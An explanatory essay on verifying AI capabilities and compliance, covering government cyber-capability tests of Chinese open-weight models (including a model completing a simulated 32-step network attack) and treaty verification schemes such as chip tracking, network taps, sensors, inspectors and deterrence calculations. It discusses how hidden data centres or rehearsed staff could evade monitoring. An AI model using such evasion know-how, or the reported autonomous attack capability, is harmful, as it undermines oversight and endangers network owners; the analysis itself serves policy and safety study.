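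CAISI still relied on the developer, Z.ai, for some things. It tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that compression had not seriously reduced performance. For mathematics, it used an answer format that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5–10% lower without that format, so a tester that ignored the developer's advice in order to be independent would have understated the model's ability.

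### Kimi K3 and a second government

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published joint results from two tests in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the agencies didn't name (Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

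The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack. For a lower-bound claim that one success is what counts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. (The simulated network had no active defenders and contained an attack path on purpose.)

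UK AISI had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had matched it with. On simulated networks it did worse, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. These comparisons put it four to seven months behind the frontier. If one of the two agencies had picked its tasks to get a particular answer, the other would probably not have matched GLM-5.2 with the same model. The agreement is less reassuring to someone in Beijing, since the two governments are allies and their testers work together.

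### Objections to CAISI's numbers

CAISI's choice of weights affects the size of the gap, so a critic can say that the weights made it large. CAISI counts the five domains equally, so the hacking puzzles make up 20% of the total while each of the three mathematics benchmarks makes up less than 7%. In a plain average of the percentages, which is not CAISI's method, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 20 points if the domains count equally and by 14 if the nine benchmarks do.

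No choice of weights would put DeepSeek ahead of GPT-5.5, though, because GPT-5.5 scores at least as high on every row. But DeepSeek beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, so someone who cares mostly about mathematics could reasonably rank it above Opus 4.6. A relying party can check in a few minutes whether different weights would change the ranking in any published table, which is a good reason to insist on the separate scores.

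Choosing other benchmarks could change the estimated gap more than reweighting these would. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but challenges that result with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis that shows a steady gap. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. These three measures cover different skills and different groups of models, so they could all be accurate. Still, I find the eight-month estimate less solid than the scores behind it.

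The token cap also makes the comparison less fair, because tokens cost more for some models than for others. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. It is unclear whether 70 attempts would get further than one, since the model might get stuck at the same step every time. UK AISI also says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

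Government testers may also have an interest in the results. The centre's official mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. An agency with that mission might want a Chinese model to look weak, so that customers buy American, or dangerous, so that governments restrict it. Committing to benchmarks in advance doesn't stop anyone from suppressing a whole report. Congressman Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna 2026) cites press reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing some of its assessments.

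CAISI's published reports don't look like crude propaganda, since they include findings that didn't serve the agency's apparent interest. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its report on GLM-5.2 praises that model's resistance to hijacking.

### What others can rerun

Sceptics of CAISI's motives can check much of its work themselves. Anyone, including DeepSeek, can download the same weights, run the seven public benchmarks in the same open-source harness under the same token caps, and compare the results. If CAISI had made up the 32% on the hacking puzzles, DeepSeek could expose it. A full run would be useful anyway, because CAISI estimated this figure from a subset of the puzzles.

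Outsiders can't do this with PortBench, the benchmark CAISI relies on most when it disputes Z.ai's comparison with Opus. Secrecy helps keep the questions out of training data, but readers then have to take the tester's word for the result. A tester could reduce this problem by publishing questions after replacing them, or by letting a neutral third party run the hidden test.

Honest testers can also get different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 later the same month. The difference is trivial next to a score of 76%, but if a treaty had set its limit at 23%, only the joint report would have shown a violation.

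Mistakes in the test itself can be larger. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. UK AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than the testers intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

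### Models that outsiders can't download

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 this thoroughly because both were available to download. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the joint report came out, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

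Even a downloadable model takes a lot of hardware to run. MeriTalk reported that CAISI itself has had to look for companies that could host open-weight models for it. Moonshot describes its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about 3 terabytes, which is more than the combined memory of 20 H200 chips. A county benefits agency will therefore rely on someone else's test.

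Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows that outsiders can't check every claim about a model just by downloading it. Moonshot says that removing hacking-related data from the model's training cut its score on an internal hacking benchmark to 81.0%, from 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them in October, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company has since released the weights (People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026)), so outsiders can measure how well the model hacks. To confirm that the precautions made it worse at hacking, they would also need the comparison version and Moonshot's benchmark.

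Testing a closed model requires the developer's permission. CAISI accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services, and for its capability tests it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. A Chinese agency would need OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5.5 in the same way, while CAISI could test DeepSeek without anyone's cooperation. Neither government can download a model that the other side has never released.

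## The case for physical and technical evidence

A government that can't download a rival's model may still be able to see the building where the rival trained it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips need electricity, cooling and staff. Supporters of physical evidence argue that these are much harder to misreport than a test score. A developer can lower a model's score by testing it with a poorly built harness, and outsiders may never notice. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and the developer would have to hide it from satellites, the electricity company and everyone who built it.

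The chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They think a covert factory for such chips is infeasible today. A treaty body could therefore count AI chips as they leave the factory. It could not do the same for algorithms or for the weights of a finished model, which fit on a few disks.

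Counting chips also gives some evidence for a completeness claim, which self-reports and tests hardly touch. If inspectors know how many chips exist and can account for nearly all of them, the remainder limits how large a secret project could be. (None of this helps the benefits agency, because an electricity meter can't tell it whether the software sorts applications correctly.)

### Four claims to confirm

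The most detailed plan for using such evidence comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that the research organisation RAND released before peer review. It covers only large projects, meaning those that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A state, or a company under its authority, first declares its large data centres and what it ran in them. The other side then has to confirm four things:

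1. Each declared model or output came from the code, data and amount of computing that the declaration gives.
2. The declared models have the properties that the rules require, such as a score below some limit on a hacking test.
3. The known data centres did no large jobs apart from the declared ones.
4. No large data centres are missing from the list.

If all four are true, no large violation can have taken place, although several small ones might add up to a large one.

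To confirm the third claim, a verifier compares the computing time a data centre had available with the time its declared jobs used. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 14 million, the verifier has to find out what happened to the other 400,000. Baker and colleagues prefer to track computing because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

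Confirming the second claim still takes a good test, but physical evidence gives some assurance that the testers have the right models, and all of them. A state that wants to cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part.

### Three ways to watch the machines

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims by itself. Three of them monitor the hardware.

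One method would use security features inside AI chips to keep signed records of what each chip ran. This gives the fullest view of a chip's work, because every other method has to infer it from outside. The features could also stop chips from running without a licence, which would make a hidden data centre useless. Chipmakers already sell versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt the features would withstand attack by a determined state, and engineers can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture. The method also can't cover older chips without strong security features until they are replaced, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

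Verifiers could also place taps, devices that sample passing data, on the cables between chips or servers. Training and answering users' questions produce different traffic, so an analyst could check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Some taps could be installed in existing data centres. Taps that capture all the traffic would require new designs for the hardware next to the chips, while those placed further away capture only part of it. An analyst can learn little from encrypted data unless the operator shares the key. Nobody has yet found a complete way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

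The third option is to use sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier first checks a sample of the declared jobs by rerunning parts of them on trusted machines, then uses the sensor readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and compares that estimate with the declared total. The sensors can be simple and need not interfere with the chips, but the estimates are rough, and a small secret job could fall within the margin of error. Narrowing that margin might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

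Taps and sensors work only at sites where someone has installed them. To deal with hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues propose either having verifiers track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or building servers that stop working when they detect a violation or tampering.

### Three ways to learn from people

The remaining layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

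Under a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared and report anything false. Baker and colleagues suggest offering anonymous channels and rewards, and holding regular in-person meetings with the verifiers so that a state can't easily cut its staff off from them. Such a programme can produce evidence on any of the four claims, and governments know how to set one up. Under a treaty, though, the authorities may be the ones cheating, so an employee would take a much greater risk than under a law such as SB 53.

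Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Interviews are cheap and have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against staff who have rehearsed their answers. More reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent, using informants, intercepted communications and computer intrusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence. An agency that accuses a rival of running a secret data centre may not want to reveal how it knows, so a neutral state has to decide whether to believe the accusation.

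All three methods work badly against a project run by a few loyal people under close surveillance. Such projects will become easier as AI takes over more of the research, and Anthropic's figures on its own research suggest that AI has already begun taking over research there. A secret data centre would still need people to build and repair it.

### What six layers are worth

Suppose that each layer catches half of all violations and that the layers fail independently. (The numbers are invented.) A violation escapes only if all six miss it:

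P(caught) = 1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 98%

So six mediocre methods can make a very good one. But the result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that in 40% of cases the violator has some advantage that defeats every layer at once, while in the other 60% each layer catches five violations out of six. Each layer still catches half of all violations (0.6 × 5/6), and yet together they catch only:

P(caught) = 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)⁶) ≈ 60%

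Some of the plan's six methods share obvious weaknesses. A small, loyal staff weakens all three methods that rely on people, and taps and sensors would both miss an unknown site. It would be safer to treat the six methods as two or three groups. If three independent groups each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 88%.

Baker and colleagues point out, however, that defeating one layer can expose the violator to detection by another. Tampering with chips takes engineers, and any of them might talk. The paper also lists 15 supplementary methods, including satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites. It doesn't count these among its six layers because a determined state could get around each one, but doing so also takes money and accomplices.

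More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly flagged an honest state in 5% of years, the state would face at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. An alarm therefore can't lead straight to sanctions. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

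### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Most of the technical layers don't yet exist in a form that a state would trust to check a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states could often make up for this by granting more access. If chips can't reliably report their own location, inspectors can count them on site and install cameras to check that they stay there. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the paper describes such visits as possible almost immediately with current technology. However, a state must let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

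The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and it wants governments to prevent this. It therefore has a reason to hope that verification can work, which makes its admissions of verification's weaknesses more credible. MIRI's Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone can use them.

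One method they favour uses physical access to reduce the need to read anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers to users' questions take up little data and would still get through. Large training runs need groups of chips to exchange far more data, so the slow connections would make those runs inefficient. Inspectors would then have to check the cabling and make sure nobody changed it, which is much easier than understanding the software.

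Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips before data centres. A developer can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so five sites of 5,000 chips might replace one site of 25,000, and a search for very large buildings would miss them. Secret data centres may also be hard to find, while the supply chain for chips is narrow. And chips are closer to what the treaty is meant to control, since many data centres have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres but expect a register of chips to be more reliable.

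The apparent disagreement with Baker and colleagues, who treat inspections for undeclared sites as a mere supplement, arises mostly because the two groups are discussing different tasks. Inspectors can count chips and seal doors at a declared site, but to find an undeclared one they first have to know where to look, which is why MIRI's researchers want to register chips at the factory. Factory registration would not cover chips sold before it began.

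### A draft treaty between the United States and China

MIRI researchers later worked these ideas into a full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to prevent anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity. These are its main limits on training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
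|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, with American and Chinese inspectors on site approving in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The ban would constrain AI developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit.

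Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and register the chips with a new technical body. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop wherever it couldn't track them. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor how the declared chips are used. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This shutdown rule is expensive, but it is the most convincing answer to the objection that the monitoring technology isn't ready.

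The drafters cite precedents from arms control. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The drafters say these precedents show that monitoring and inspection are politically and practically possible, but acknowledge that they don't show the same measures would work for AI.

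The 16-chip figure follows from the limits on training. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The bookkeeping has to be precise. The 400,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example are less than 3% of that data centre's monthly total, but on the same assumptions they would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. Baker and colleagues think sensors suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter, and this isn't such a rule.

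### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked which part of each would fail first as the limit on computing was lowered. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive but still works, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Tracking new chips also works as long as so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips fails first, because a small site leaves fewer traces and resembles a much larger number of ordinary buildings.

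Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. In one test, a computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Larger sites have distinctive cooling equipment, whereas a site with 1,000 chips has equipment similar to a hotel's or supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They think hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

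At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, and ignoring the losses from connecting more chips, 10,000 H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would take 12 days. A treaty with this limit therefore has to find sites far smaller than those that satellites reliably detect, and MIRI expects finding them to become "quite difficult" below 100 chips. The draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, police investigations and whistleblowers to find the sites that satellites miss. These methods work well if the government wants to find the chips, but much less well if it is hiding them itself.

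A higher limit would be easier to police. Two of the eight proposals ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a run of that size would take 10,000 chips more than three years. But that limit permits runs a thousand times as large as MIRI would allow. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit they can check and one that MIRI's researchers consider safe.

The public record of chips is incomplete too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located facilities containing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips. A million is still far too many to offer much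 reassurance about secret projects, but a million H100s would need about 1,000 megawatts, so they would be hard to gather in one place unnoticed.

### From computing power to capability

Even if all of this works, a state can prove only that it has trained nothing above the agreed compute limit. The other side wants to know what the models can do, and MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for that.

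The proxy's advantage over any test is that inspectors can know the size of a training run before it starts. MIRI would prefer its agreement to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A test can reveal a dangerous capability only once the model exists, and by then it may be too late to undo. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a state could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

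Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it is a ninth of the original after two years, and if it falls sixfold a year, it is a thirty-sixth. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ operations therefore allows more capable models every year.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, collects several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, finds that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months (about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). Another estimate finds that better algorithms cut the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting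 for cheaper hardware. Barnett cites a wider range for training, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how these rates would affect a limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share still needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁶ do today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | About 1/3 | 8 years |
| 2.7-fold | About 1/7 | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1/9 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1/36 | 2.6 years |
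| 60-fold | 1/3,600 | 1.1 years |

Several of the estimates are close to threefold, which seems a reasonable planning assumption, but a treaty should still work if the gain is sixfold. The language-model estimate covers progress only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and newer methods suggest somewhat faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale for 179 models without assuming any link between compute and capability. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

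A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may depend more on the size of the training run than on the date. The two are easy to confuse because training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the argument is right, some new methods help large runs much more than small ones, and a low compute limit would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. That would help a treaty like MIRI's, but the argument is too uncertain for a treaty to rely on.

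Falling compute needs also make hidden chips more dangerous. In MIRI's draft, a group of 16 unmonitored chips is tolerable because it needs two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If compute needs fall threefold each year, then after two years the same chips could match that result in 81 days. If they fall sixfold each year, it would take 20 days. The coalition could lower its limits, but then it would have to find smaller groups of chips, and finding hidden chips is already the part most likely to fail.

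In the conference version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit will become more capable, perhaps much more. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well. Barnett suggests that verifiers could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the field, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. That reasoning fails if AI systems can do the research themselves, because the government would no longer need to recruit those people.

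Baker and colleagues are more modest, doubting that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn what new systems can do and have time to prepare defences before many others can build similar systems.

Some gains in capability need no extra training. A better harness can raise a model's score sharply, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, and a limit on training would not catch this. Reasoning models can also do better when they run for longer. Detecting these gains would require monitoring how people use existing models, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

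## The case that rivals cannot verify each other well enough

Chip records, network taps and visiting inspectors all require a state to let its rival into the buildings where it develops some of its most valuable technology. Sceptics doubt that powerful states will agree to this, and expect any that do to keep arguing about what the inspectors missed. They accept that monitoring would catch some cheating, but think rivals won't accept enough of it to justify trusting each other. They therefore think a state should sign only agreements it could tolerate even if the other side cheated.

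In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an inspector can also be a spy. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other things too. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

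### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies the same reasoning to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and let the other monitor it. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for site access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

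This requires much less of the parties than MIRI's draft treaty, because both countries could keep building whatever they liked, and each would get only a warning of what the other was about to train. If rivals can't verify even this, they have little hope of verifying a cap on capability.

A government might want such a deal if it expects any lead in AI to be small and temporary, since it would then gain more from avoiding surprises than from hiding its own work. If governments expect a lead to become permanent, the country behind would still welcome the warnings, but the country ahead would have no reason to give them. Daley assumes a shared interest in warning without claiming that one exists.

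### How inspection can create more doubt

Daley takes the first step of his argument from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An arms deal needs enough transparency for each side to catch the other cheating. But an inspector who can see that much may also see weaknesses that the inspector's side could exploit in a war. If the transparency needed to catch cheating is more than is safe, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

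How bad this trade-off is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and distinctive, so a rival can count them by satellite without going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Outsiders can see a large AI cluster's building and power supply, but the same chips may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack,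 Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) calls this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves its rival in doubt. The doubt is hard to remove because a state that must declare its runs also has to show that it has carried out no others. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for such negative claims among the main challenges of AI verification. An accuser needs to find only one secret run, whereas an honest state has to account for all its chips, including those in buildings it has good reasons to keep closed.

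A state's refusal to open a building is also weak evidence that it is cheating. Suppose that one state in ten is cheating, that cheaters always refuse access to a military data centre, and that honest states refuse 80% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance that a state is cheating from 10% to only about 12%.

Domestic politics makes the doubt more damaging. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban used a real technical problem. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty, while supporters stressed how hard this would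 be to do and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

A threshold for training runs would invite similar disputes. Politicians could ask how small a secret run the monitors can detect, how they would count one run divided among several companies, and when better algorithms will make the threshold obsolete. These are good questions, and some would expose real defects, but people who oppose the agreement for other reasons could also use them to stop it. To answer them, the government would have to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the other side's fear of spying.

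Daley argues that better technology could make this cycle worse. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of routine reports can also use them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. It could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with a better system, so a cautious state will judge each disclosure by the most that anyone might ever learn from it.

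Daley offers a plausible mechanism for this last step, but gives no example of better monitoring making a deal harder to reach. The history of test bans suggests that better instruments can help, though slowly. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Three years later the US Senate voted the treaty down, partly because of doubts about verification, and it has never entered into force.

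Supporters of AI verification dispute that the cycle is inescapable. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and military use of the same systems. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal relies on special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where programs could confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data.

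Some of the hardware exists in early form. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that uses network taps to check the work of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, far fewer than a country's whole stock. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo makes such equipment and so has an interest in the field's success, but published failures would be valuable evidence whoever paid for them.

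Daley recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, and that they measure what each method leaks as well as what it detects. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

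### Detecting a serious violation in time

An older reply from arms controllers is that verification never had to be perfect. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, explained the standard to the Senate in 1988, during hearings on the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Under this standard the Soviet Union might hide a few missiles undetected, but each side had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few more would have changed very little.

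The IAEA turned the same idea into numbers for its nuclear inspections. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA also sets a deadline for detecting a diversion of each type of material, based roughly on how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detection |
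|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These numbers make the inspectors' task clear, but inspectors who meet them at declared sites can still miss a secret programme. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in the 1980s while it pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at places the inspectors didn't visit. The agency learned how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War, and later obtained broader powers to look for undeclared activity.

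An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and training compute is the obvious candidate. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because plutonium's physical properties don't change. (Critics think the figure was always too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.) A compute figure would have to fall as algorithms improve. Negotiators would need a rule for lowering it automatically, because reopening the treaty every year would give opponents repeated chances to end it.

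A better definition of "significant" would start from how much of a lead the violator gains. A one-month lead from a secret training run might matter little, but a two-year lead could matter enormously. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that such leads can be measured roughly, at least for models that somebody can test, but nobody can measure a secret model's lead until its owner uses it.

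"In time" means that detecting a violation and responding to it together take less time than the violator needs to benefit from it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 hidden H100s would take about 112 days to reach it, at the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft and ignoring the losses from connecting more chips. Suppose the violator then spends 30 days refining and testing its model. If monitors detect the run within the IAEA's shortest deadline, one month, the other side has at least 112 days to respond. With 100,000 hidden chips, the run takes 11 days, which leaves as little as 11 days to respond. That is enough time to cut off chip sales or warn hospitals and power companies to expect attacks, but probably not to train a rival model.

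A state could also cheat openly. With a million declared chips, it could expel the inspectors and, in theory, finish the same run in just over a day. Other states would know about the violation immediately but could do little about it. Building a bomb from low-enriched uranium takes months after a country expels the inspectors, and the IAEA's one-year deadline for that material depends on this delay. Large stocks of AI chips provide no such delay unless the agreement physically prevents their owner from connecting them for a big run, as Scher and Thiergart proposed.

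When a capability comes from running an existing model for longer, monitors don't even have a starting date to count from. Finding a forbidden run after the state has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". An agreement therefore needs monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have already accepted.

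### When cheating doesn't pay

Monitoring can also work by discouraging violations. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side catches it, and that the chance of being caught is p. The expected value of cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, meaning that a cheater should expect to lose, when p is greater than G/(G + L). The chance of detection has to exceed 75% if the gain is three times the loss, but only 25% if the loss is three times the gain.

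With the invented detection rates, how well the six monitoring layers deter cheating depends on how independent they are. Six fully independent layers would catch 98% of violations, which would deter cheating even if the gain from it were about 60 times the loss from being caught. Three independent groups would catch 88% and deter cheating up to a gain of seven times the loss. If a cheater could sometimes defeat every layer at once, the rate would be 60%, and cheating would be worthwhile once the gain exceeded one and a half times the loss.

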